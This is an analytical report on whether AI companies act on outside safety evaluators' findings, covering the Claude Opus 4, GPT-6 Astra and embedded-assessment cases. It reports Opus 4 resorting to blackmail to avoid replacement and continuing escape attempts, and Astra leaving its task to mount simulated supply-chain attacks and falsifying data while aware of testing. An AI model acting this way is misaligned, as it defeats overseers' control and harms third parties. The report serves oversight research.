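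Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the data and made several other changes to training, after which the model very rarely obeyed such prompts. The model also tended to continue escape attempts that were already under way. Anthropic began to address this only very late in training, so the behaviour was largely still present in the final model. In a test that left the model no other way to avoid being replaced, it often attempted blackmail, including in 84% of runs of one version of the scenario.

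Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, but similar tests of its own led it to believe that the model would now behave roughly like its other released models in such scenarios. That may well be true, but the claim that the problem was solved came only from Anthropic. Asking Apollo to repeat its tests would have been a much better check.

It's hard to tell whether Anthropic followed Apollo's advice against deploying a particular snapshot. Anthropic released a later version with a major fault repaired, so it did not overrule Apollo on the public release. The advice on internal use is harder to assess. Anthropic's staff reviewed internal and external pilot use as part of their assessment, but they did not report in the card whether the pilots used the snapshot Apollo had tested. Anthropic had also seen the problem itself, so it might have made all the repairs without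 Apollo.

### AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. OpenAI described the tests in its launch documents, and AISI published its own account on 28 September.

AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges inside a simulation. Earlier attempts at each challenge had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. AISI wanted to see whether Astra would leave its assigned task and carry out a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software other people depend on. Other AI models simulated all the responses, so Astra couldn't reach any real system.

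According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs, or about 12%, when its instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed. When the instructions ruled out access more explicitly, the rate fell to 2 in 500. Astra often asked the user for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

The card notes that Astra frequently considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked this out, the tests would be weaker evidence about its behaviour in the real world. But the card also notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly said that parts of their environment were simulated before attacking real targets. AISI was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI published the card.

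The card gives a fairly detailed account of AISI's finding, but OpenAI's shorter launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), doesn't mention it. The summary describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". Later that month, AISI announced that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity in simulations "more frequently than previous OpenAI models". The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gave AISI's figures as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol.

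| Document | What it reports about Astra leaving its assigned scope | Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's launch summary, 3 September | No figure from AISI | Astra is better |
| OpenAI's system card, 3 September | AISI saw it in 60 of 499 simulated runs, or 2 of 500 with clearer instructions | No comparison on AISI's test |
| AISI's announcement, 28 September | Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity in simulations (29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web) | Astra is worse (6.3% for Sol) |

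AISI kept experimenting after the launch, so the gap between 12% and 29.2% may come from different runs or a different way of counting. It doesn't show that OpenAI understated the number. The comparisons with Sol are more informative because they have opposite results.

Both comparisons could be right. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Sol mounted substantial attacks on off-limits infrastructure in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, monitors flagged 34 of Astra's actions as seriously misaligned and 73 of Sol's. Astra may generally stay within its instructions better than Sol but do worse in the situation that AISI tested. Someone who read only the launch summary would not learn that there was such an exception.

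OpenAI may not have had AISI's comparison with Sol by 3 September. It did have the 60 runs out of 499 that contradict a simple claim that the model stays within its scope, but it left them out of the summary. This is a mild case of reframing, since anyone who read far enough into the card could find the full result. On 9 September OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of what its alignment tests can't show. The card's change log up to 29 September doesn't mention AISI's comparison with Sol.

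There is no public sign that AISI's result changed the release. The result was directly relevant, because OpenAI had said that safeguards for a model with Astra's hacking ability must cover unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by people. OpenAI did add monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, but in the card it attributes that monitoring to its experience of using the model internally. AISI's result may have strengthened the case for the monitoring or played no part.

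A company's account can also be narrower than an evaluator's for an innocent reason, such as covering only the company's own model. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents in an earlier cyber test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". OpenAI described two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol, which sounds less serious, but it was reporting only on its own model. AISI has since examined a supply-chain attack by Anthropic's Mythos 5 in the same incident. OpenAI also noted that the agents' instructions hadn't explicitly said how they could use the internet, which AISI had itself named as a possible contributing cause.

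### Whether findings arrive in time

A finding can influence a release only if it arrives while the company can still act on it. The dates and testing periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed are patchy:

| Model | Evaluator | What is known about timing |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | METR, SecureBio and Kang | The review took several weeks and covered only changes that staff could make in 14 business days |
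| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Apollo | Apollo tested an early snapshot, and Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the final model |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | METR gave OpenAI an interim report on 1 August, six days before release |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Apollo | Apollo had three days |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | SecureBio | SecureBio agreed on five business days and received four |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | AISI | Follow-up experiments were still running at release |

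The AEF-1 standard says evaluations often need 20 business days or more, and the periods for Astra are far shorter. But the table covers only a few cases, and evaluators probably complain about short periods more than they praise long ones, so it can't show whether testing time is shrinking across the industry.

Apollo's work on Astra shows how a short testing period can limit a finding. In one simulated task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, a far lower rate than Sol's 36 of 100. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. OpenAI reported Apollo's view that, given this awareness and the limited time, the low rates weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Apollo delivered its finding before the launch, but it was essentially a statement of uncertainty, like the Thiokol engineers'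 warning about Challenger.

Even with more time, evaluators would face a trade-off between testing a model early enough for the company to change it and testing the version that will be released. Apollo tested Opus 4 when Anthropic could still retrain it, but the results described a version that Anthropic never released. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra, so those results applied to the product, but three days of testing just before a launch leave little time to fix anything. By then, a company can usually only add safeguards around the model or delay its release. Testing an early version and repeating the same tests on the final one would avoid both problems, but it would mean paying for the tests twice and keeping a few days free before launch.

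### The 2023 dispute over what OpenAI's board knew

People who took part in a decision can sometimes say what the documents leave out, though their accounts may conflict. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, it said he had not been consistently candid with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She said this had made it basically impossible for the board to know how well those processes were working.

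Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board after Altman's return, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the events and concluded that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security. Both statements could be true, because the directors could have received bad information about safety reviews and still have dismissed Altman for broader reasons. Toner's complaint was about OpenAI's own processes, so it doesn't show that anyone withheld an external evaluator's finding.

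OpenAI's board now oversees release decisions through its Safety and Security Committee, which gives directors a clearer right to ask questions than the old board seems to have had. But they still rely on executives to brief them, an arrangement Toner said had failed.

### Ignored, overruled or impossible to tell

Among these cases, only the gpt-oss review includes findings that a company clearly considered and overruled. OpenAI wrote down three important recommendations that it rejected and gave its reasons. Some of those reasons may be wrong, but outsiders can dispute them. The case of Apollo's advice on Opus 4 is nearly as clear, because Anthropic published the advice and responded to it. However, nobody outside the company knows what happened to the part about internal use.

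None of the published cases shows a company ignoring a finding. That is only slightly reassuring, because an ignored finding would leave little trace. The company would have no response to publish, and the evaluator might not have permission to publish the finding.

AISI's result on Astra is one of the cases where outsiders can't tell whether a finding influenced the deployment decision. Some OpenAI staff knew about the result, since they put it in the system card. But the card doesn't say whether the Safety Advisory Group or company leadership discussed it, or why OpenAI didn't wait for AISI to finish its experiments. From the public record, the decision-makers may have concluded that clear instructions and monitoring made the risk acceptable, or they may have read only a summary like the one OpenAI published at launch.

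## What may embedded evaluators report, and which staff may speak to them?

Embedded evaluators are external evaluators who work inside a company for a period with access to its internal systems or staff. Part of their appeal is that they could ask staff what the decision-makers had read before a release. They may also notice problems that an outside test would miss, such as a safeguard that nobody has switched on. But most of what they learn is confidential, so their value to outsiders depends on what the company lets them publish and which employees may talk to them.

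### The September promises

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said embedded evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. On 12 September Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, pledged to follow Anthropic and promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Days later OpenAI said assessors, its word for these evaluators, should have "editorial independence".

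Access and the right to publish are of little use without each other. An evaluator with an employee's access but no right to publish could help the company's safety team, but it couldn't correct a misleading system card. If it could publish anything but saw only what the company chose to show it, it would have little to report.

Neither promise was precise. A "key finding" might be only the conclusion, or might include the caveats and the recommendation. "Employee-like" access is unclear because few employees can open every file. METR suggested a more workable definition in October. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR thought evaluators should ideally have the same code and infrastructure access as an employee who studies similar questions. An evaluator examining Lapwing's account monitoring would then see roughly what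 the monitoring team sees.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 September that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. The principles included time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI also wanted both sides to agree on scope and access before testing, and to disclose methods and conflicts of interest. Assessors would control their findings, while companies could protect sensitive information. Those last two principles conflict whenever a finding depends on sensitive information, which will happen often with an embedded evaluator.

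Evaluators published their own minimum conditions the same month, in an open letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. A company can retaliate quietly by not inviting an evaluator back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside.

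Evaluators can also use the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard to disclose the terms they accepted. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, plans to do this for its work at OpenAI, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. If other evaluators did the same, readers could compare the terms that different companies offer. Each company would also know that readers could see which conditions it had refused, though the standard can't force it to improve its terms.

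### The October negotiations

In October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two anonymous people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October both companies were still asking for strict editorial control. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

The companies worried that evaluators' staff would take trade secrets to competitors, so negotiators discussed having company employees observe the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Both measures could also affect findings. An engineer is less likely to mention a problem to an evaluator when another employee is observing. A ban on working at two companies would make it harder to produce comparisons like the one in METR's Frontier Risk Report.

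Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

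Anthropic's reply did not rule out that the description fitted some of its discussions. Under OpenAI's reply, the company could give up approval of the full text and still control every confidential passage. Reuters also saw a contract of a kind that AI companies already use, which can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Still, OpenAI's stated position is better than the terms METR had in 2025, when OpenAI had to approve an entire report.

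Cases are hardest when the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence about risk. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, Anthropic withheld an estimate of training compute from its 2025 sabotage report. A competitor would want the number, and METR considered it material. A promise of editorial independence doesn't settle who decides such cases.

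### What OpenAI agreed with its four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements with the four assessors on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on scope, a secure workspace, disputes, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord, but thezvi pointed out that it didn't mention Altman's pledge of 12 September.

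| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training runs | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
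| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

#### Scope

A company can decide what a report is about even if it never edits the text. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months and look for "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment, or the controls on them. OpenAI describes the work as a test of four claims: that training did not incentivise subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

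It helps that these are claims of safety, because if Apollo can't get enough data on one, the natural conclusion is that nobody has established it. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, a lack of data counted in favour of flying. Apollo also plans to list the questions it couldn't assess. A summary could still turn "we couldn't assess this" into "Apollo found no problems", but a reader who checked the report would see the mistake.

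METR's assessment covers a single training run. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can sample intermediate versions of the model and records from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its post that this is less than METR had proposed, which was a broad survey of misalignment. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the gap, though a summary of the announcement could easily omit the footnote. METR and OpenAI have only preliminarily agreed on another assessment, of the monitoring itself.

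Transluce will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. It can ask for more access during that time, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, so any refusal will be public. This also helps with a problem the Hugging Face investigators had, because readers will see which limits Transluce tried to change as well as which ones remained.

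None of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures, though thezvi considers such checks a primary job for an embedded evaluator. An assessor who did this could find out whether the Safety Advisory Group read an outside report or only a paragraph about it. The closest planned work is a follow-up by Transluce in early 2027, which would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results inform release decisions. OpenAI and Transluce say they intend to do this but haven't finalised the details.

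#### Disputes and access to the board

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce describes as an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. Every step of the appeal stays within OpenAI's own organisation, though the committee is outside its management.

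The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This may be the most useful term in any of the agreements for the people who oversee OpenAI's executives, because they can compare what the executives tell them with the evaluator's own text, including anything lawyers removed from the public version.

The directors still have to read and understand the report. A committee without the technical background might not understand a long report on alignment tests, as Cohen and Levinthal's work on absorptive capacity would suggest. Someone may then offer the directors a summary, and Transluce would be the safest author.

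#### Conflicts of interest

Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible before giving someone access to unreleased models, but the power to approve staff would also let a company keep out a known critic by calling her a security risk. Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for having this power over several of the teams, though it gave no example of OpenAI misusing it.

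Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will use its own platform to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will also publish some of what it learns, but ITPro quotes OpenAI as calling its own researchers the "primary audience". To thezvi, this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a firm that has turned down one offer may expect another, and its owners wouldn't want to publish something that ruled one out. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but readers should treat its publications more like joint research than an audit.

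OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and "cool off" periods. Such rules usually restrict where people can work after they have had confidential access, so they can protect trade secrets without a company having to watch evaluators while they work. But if the cool-off is long, a small evaluator may have to choose between working with OpenAI and working with every other company, and skilled staff may refuse to be embedded.

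#### Time before publication

OpenAI's protocols include responsible disclosure periods. The idea comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the company and gives it time to fix the flaw before telling the public. Waiting makes sense for the Lapwing bypass, since publishing it immediately would help attackers.

But a disclosure period suits some parts of a finding better than others. Publishing the method of the bypass is dangerous until the company has repaired the safeguard, whereas the advice to hold back general release is useful only before the release. If the evaluator has to wait 60 days to publish anything and the company launches Lapwing on day 30, the public learns of the advice a month too late, even if its wording is unchanged. A better rule would delay the dangerous details but let the evaluator publish its conclusion and recommendation immediately, or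 by the day of release at the latest.

### Can OpenAI block an unfavourable finding?

Apollo's terms, at least, don't let OpenAI openly remove findings for being unfavorable. As thezvi quotes them, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports a similar rule for what Apollo gets to see. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it could look bad. Mother Jones complains that OpenAI has the final say on much of what assessors investigate, but this complaint is about scope and access, so it doesn't contradict Apollo.

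These terms therefore don't give the company a veto over bad news, but the word "simply" makes the protection weaker than it looks. Evidence for an embarrassing finding is often confidential too, which gives the company a permitted reason for the redaction as well as a forbidden one. Lapwing's developer could ask the evaluator to remove the rising success rate because it reveals how the safeguard works. That reason would be true, and the evaluator couldn't prove that the developer also had another motive.

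Apollo's best defence is its right to explain how a redaction affects both its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. METR's redaction summary statements cover only the effect on conclusions. If the Lapwing evaluator had Apollo's right and lost the trend in its results to a redaction, it could tell readers that they had no way to judge whether attackers with more time would do better.

Apollo uses "meta-transparency" rights to mean being allowed to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce has editorial control of its report and can tell the public if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

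The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger restriction than redaction because it covers all results, favourable or not, whatever anyone's motive. Every model is internal-only before its release, so an evaluator that got past Lapwing's safeguards a month before launch couldn't tell the public while people could still object to the launch. Transluce doesn't explain whether it could publish the results once OpenAI had released the model. This matters in practice because Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model. Until release, the only protection is the committee's unredacted copy, which keeps directors informed but doesn't stop them from doing nothing.

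### What happens to an employee's remark

Conversations are harder to control than documents and test results, which have a clear owner and can be marked confidential. OpenAI's rules for conversations are also stricter. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to an NPR story republished by Boise State Public Radio. Apollo can publish information based on discussions with employees only if OpenAI provides an attestation (a formal statement confirming what Apollo learned) or Apollo can establish the point independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose this and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

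Suppose Lapwing's developer has adopted the same rules. An engineer joins an embedded evaluator at lunch and says, "We only read about one in ten of the alerts from account monitoring." This matters because account monitoring was the committee's reason for releasing Lapwing before the repair.

If the engineer is an approved contact, the evaluator can ask her what happens to the other nine alerts. Otherwise, the evaluator has to stop and tell the company before discussing it further. The engineer would then know that her managers were aware of the conversation, and many people in her place would decide not to continue. The evaluator can ask the company to approve her as a contact, as OpenAI says its own assessors may do, but by naming her, the evaluator would reveal to her managers where the remark came from.

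Suppose the evaluator gets as far as asking for an attestation. What the public learns depends on the company's reply:

| The company's reply | What the evaluator might publish |
|---|---|
| It confirms the remark | "The company confirms that staff read about one alert in ten." |
| It confirms something milder | "The company confirms that staff review alerts in order of priority." |
| It refuses | "The company declined to confirm a statement about how staff review alerts, so we can't conclude that monitoring would stop attackers." |
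| It refuses, but the evaluator finds the alert records | "Records show that staff opened 9% of alerts last month." (The company could ask for a redaction.) |

The milder attestation is the more worrying one because it is probably true, yet it replaces a warning with reassurance. Staff who read a tenth of the alerts presumably do start with the worst. An evaluator should treat a substitute like this as a refusal of the original statement and tell readers so.

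There are good reasons for a rule like this. The engineer may be wrong, perhaps because she doesn't know that an automated system handles the other nine alerts, or that the company hired more reviewers last week. Asking the company gives it a chance to correct a false rumour before it reaches the newspapers. But attestation also reverses a check that METR hoped to make at Anthropic in 2025, by interviewing employees to find out whether the company's official answers were accurate. Under attestation, the evaluator uses the company's official answers to check what employees say. If an employee's account conflicts with the company's, and the evaluator can't find records to settle the matter, only the company's version gets published.

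Lawyers may also make attestations rare. A formal statement that staff ignore most alerts would help anyone suing the company, so even an honest company could easily decide to attest to as little as possible. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in the same week that OpenAI announced these agreements.

#### What a refusal tells readers

The right to report a refusal partly makes up for this. In Dye's model of disclosure, a company can hide bad results because outsiders don't know whether there is anything to hide. When an evaluator publishes a refusal, outsiders learn that the evaluator heard something specific and that the company wouldn't confirm it.

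How much readers should infer from a refusal depends on how often companies refuse for innocent reasons. Suppose half of all requests concern a damaging statement, and the company refuses 60% of those. Suppose it also refuses 20% of the harmless ones, because they involve trade secrets or the employee was mistaken. Out of 100 requests, it refuses 30 damaging ones and 10 harmless ones. After a refusal, a reader should therefore put the chance that the statement was damaging at 75%, up from 50%.

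A company that refused every request would leave the reader's estimate at 50%, because its refusals would carry no information. The company could defend this as a neutral policy of never commenting on staff conversations. So an evaluator should publish how many attestations it requested and how many it received, and the refusals that affected its conclusions. Readers could then tell a company that refuses one request in ten from one that refuses them all.

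#### People the evaluators never meet

The rules apply only to remarks that evaluators hear. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. These are probably Apollo and Transluce, because OpenAI's descriptions of their work mention researchers who can provide context. Von Arx also noted that no assessor has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message one another. She thinks interviews help evaluators find out what they are missing.

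Access to Slack would help in the alert example because an evaluator could search for old messages about the backlog without asking anyone to take a risk. It would also expose a lot of private and irrelevant conversation, so a company could fairly object to unlimited access. Letting the evaluator search only the monitoring team's channels would be a reasonable compromise.

OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That seems true of the models, since an assessor who can query unreleased versions and read their raw reasoning has more access than most outsiders have ever had. But the promise was of employee-like access, and employees can talk to one another. Transluce wrote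 that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The rules on staff contact came about six weeks after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, the same role as the technical contact in the Lapwing example. Balesni has said that he also helped investigate the attack.

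All three went public on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced. He believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

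Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards. Wang had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up, and over a thousand staff at leading AI companies had used it in an open letter in July.

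OpenAI said that the three had more than once violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It described a "significant breach of trust" that their letter to the company hadn't mentioned. It denied that the decisions had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said that it had never dismissed anyone for doing that. METR declined to comment.

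The two sides may be describing some of the same conversations. In a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, sources said that OpenAI had parted with the researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Korbak would presumably say that the same conversations were part of his job. The two sides dispute whether the conversations broke a clear rule, and whether OpenAI would still have dismissed the researchers if they had criticised it less.

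The public evidence can't settle either question. OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers mishandled, who received it, which policy it broke, or whether all three did the same thing. It says it generally keeps employment matters private. This is normal and sometimes legally prudent, but it means nobody can check OpenAI's account. The researchers' account is also incomplete. They may not know everything the investigation found, and because they have just lost their jobs, they have a reason to prefer an explanation that reflects well on them.

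Many outsiders believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's history, as thezvi explained. For example, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee, says the company fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. This history makes suspicion reasonable, but we can't tell from it what happened to these three researchers.

#### The effect on informal conversations

The dismissals could make staff more cautious even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. Colleagues know that three people who worked on safety lost their jobs, and that two of them were closely involved with an outside investigation, but they don't know exactly what the three did wrong. Because they can't tell what is forbidden, safety staff who would once have phoned an evaluator to recover a missing caveat may now ask a lawyer first, or not phone at all.

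The researchers wrote in their letter that communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that used to be normal. The Indian Express described the letter as addressed to the Safety and Security Committee. The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to support open dialogue between its researchers and outside safety groups. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations.

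The November protocols make the rules somewhat clearer. An approved contact knows that OpenAI has agreed to the conversation, so she can answer an assessor's questions with less fear than Korbak might have felt in her place. But anyone who isn't on the list now has a more obvious reason to keep quiet. If managers choose contacts they expect to be discreet, staff with bad news are more likely to be left off the list. The people who know most about a neglected safeguard may also be too junior for anyone to think of approving them.

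All three researchers regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge and argue that their structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Balesni recalled that, in the week he left, outside auditors were still negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to access and scope. He said he had asked colleagues why these talks were happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni is not a neutral witness, but the published terms support him on access.

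### Anthropic and Faculty

Anthropic had made less visible progress by October. In September it named Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and said it was still working out what evaluators could access and how they would report their findings. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report.

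Accenture is also a commercial partner of Anthropic and helps clients adopt Claude. A harsh report from Faculty could therefore hurt sales of a product its parent company has an interest in. The nonprofits working at OpenAI have a different weakness, because they need access for their research and OpenAI can withdraw it. Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of one partner, so Faculty might in some ways find it easier to be blunt. But Faculty's staff would have to be willing to damage a relationship that matters to colleagues elsewhere in Accenture, and readers can't tell whether they are. Faculty could reduce this doubt by publishing its terms, including any rule that keeps Accenture's sales staff from seeing or influencing its reports.

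The approval rights that Anthropic reserves with new evaluators are harder to defend. Anthropic says it reserves them because these reviewers are still learning how its models operate and establishing a working relationship. Newcomers do make mistakes, and Anthropic should be able to point them out, but a right to comment is enough for that. If the evaluator won't correct something Anthropic thinks is wrong, the company can publish its objection next to the report. A right to approve also lets Anthropic stop the report, which is the kind of editorial control that Amodei said evaluators should be free from.

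The arrangement also applies to the evaluators least able to resist it. METR has a reputation to lose if it lets a company rewrite its conclusions, and people would notice if it stopped publishing. A new firm has neither protection. Anthropic also approves a new firm's reports for a period before the firm can expect the freedom of an established evaluator, and a firm whose early reports are harsh may never gain that freedom. It isn't clear whether Anthropic counts Faculty as new.

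Established evaluators can evidently publish findings about Anthropic that alarm people. In November METR released an assessment of how much the company was using AI to speed up its model development, and some people in the field called for new regulation in response, according to NPR. Faculty's first report will be a better test of Anthropic's terms for newcomers, if readers learn whether Anthropic had to approve it.

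## Which reporting rules in other fields keep findings intact?

AI companies and their evaluators negotiate reporting terms separately for each engagement, so a new evaluator can end up with worse terms than METR for similar work. Auditors in some other fields have less to negotiate, because the law determines whom they report to and what happens if nobody acts on a finding. These rules have also been in force long enough for people to see how they fail.

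### A direct line to the board

An outside accounting firm audits each company listed on an American stock exchange and reports directly to the company's audit committee, a group of directors who may not take consulting fees from the company or be otherwise affiliated with it. The committee also hires the auditor, sets its pay and settles its disagreements with management. These rules come from section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78j–1*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, applies them through the stock exchanges, which must refuse to list a company that doesn't comply.

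A direct reporting line mainly prevents a finding from going to the wrong recipient. The finding about Lapwing, the invented AI model, passed through four relays and reached the board last, only as "a weakness in the safeguards". If the evaluator had reported to a board committee, as an auditor does, the directors would have heard about the working attack code from the people who obtained it.

The auditor must also give the committee some information even if the directors don't ask for it. If the auditor and management have discussed different acceptable ways of treating an item in the accounts, the auditor has to describe the alternatives, their consequences and the one it prefers. It also has to pass on other important written communications with management, such as a list of errors that management didn't correct. This guards against omission and reframing, because the committee learns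 about any disagreement and what each side thought. Under a similar rule, the directors in the Lapwing case would have read both the evaluator's view that 18 successes in 60 attempts was a minimum and the safety team's view that monitoring would catch attackers.

#### When an auditor finds an illegal act

A direct line doesn't help if the directors hear a finding and do nothing. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, deals with this problem when an auditor comes across signs that the company has broken the law. The process has five steps:

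| Step | What has to happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The auditor works out whether an illegal act probably occurred and how it could affect the accounts | None in the statute |
| 2 | The auditor tells management and makes sure the audit committee is adequately informed, unless the act is clearly inconsequential | As soon as practicable |
| 3 | If the company doesn't put a serious problem right, the auditor reports its conclusions directly to the board | As soon as practicable |
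| 4 | The company notifies the SEC and sends the auditor a copy of the notice | One business day after the board receives the report |
| 5 | If the auditor doesn't get its copy in time, it sends its own report to the SEC | One more business day |

The auditor can also resign at step 5, but it still has to send the report. The SEC should therefore hear about the problem within two business days after the board receives the auditor's conclusions.

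Silence can hide a bad result in Dye's model of disclosure, but the last two steps under section 10A prevent this, because the auditor must send the regulator its full report if the company says nothing. The law also makes it safer for the auditor to speak than to stay silent, since nobody can bring a private lawsuit over what the auditor writes in such a report, and the SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send one. An AI evaluator under a confidentiality agreement is in roughly the opposite position, because it may break its contract by speaking.

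One of the process's three weaknesses is that the company writes the first notice to the SEC. The statute doesn't require the company to attach the auditor's report, and the auditor must send its report to the SEC only if it doesn't receive a copy of the notice. A company could therefore meet the deadline with a mildly worded notice, though that would be risky because the auditor would see the wording.

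Step 3 also has strict conditions. The illegal act must have a material effect on the accounts, management and the board must both have failed to take timely and appropriate action, and that failure must be serious enough to justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation. A company that has begun a slow repair may be able to argue that it is already acting. Lapwing's developer could say much the same about a promise to fix the safeguard in the first update.

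Finally, an escalation rule helps only if the auditor is willing to reach an unwelcome conclusion. Section 10A was already law when the energy company Enron collapsed in the early 2000s. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) attributes the rule's failure in that case to the auditor, Arthur Andersen, which was earning millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored the company's wrongdoing. In 2002 Congress addressed this problem more directly by barring auditors from providing most consulting services to companies they audit and requiring the partners who lead and review an audit to hand over to someone else after five years.

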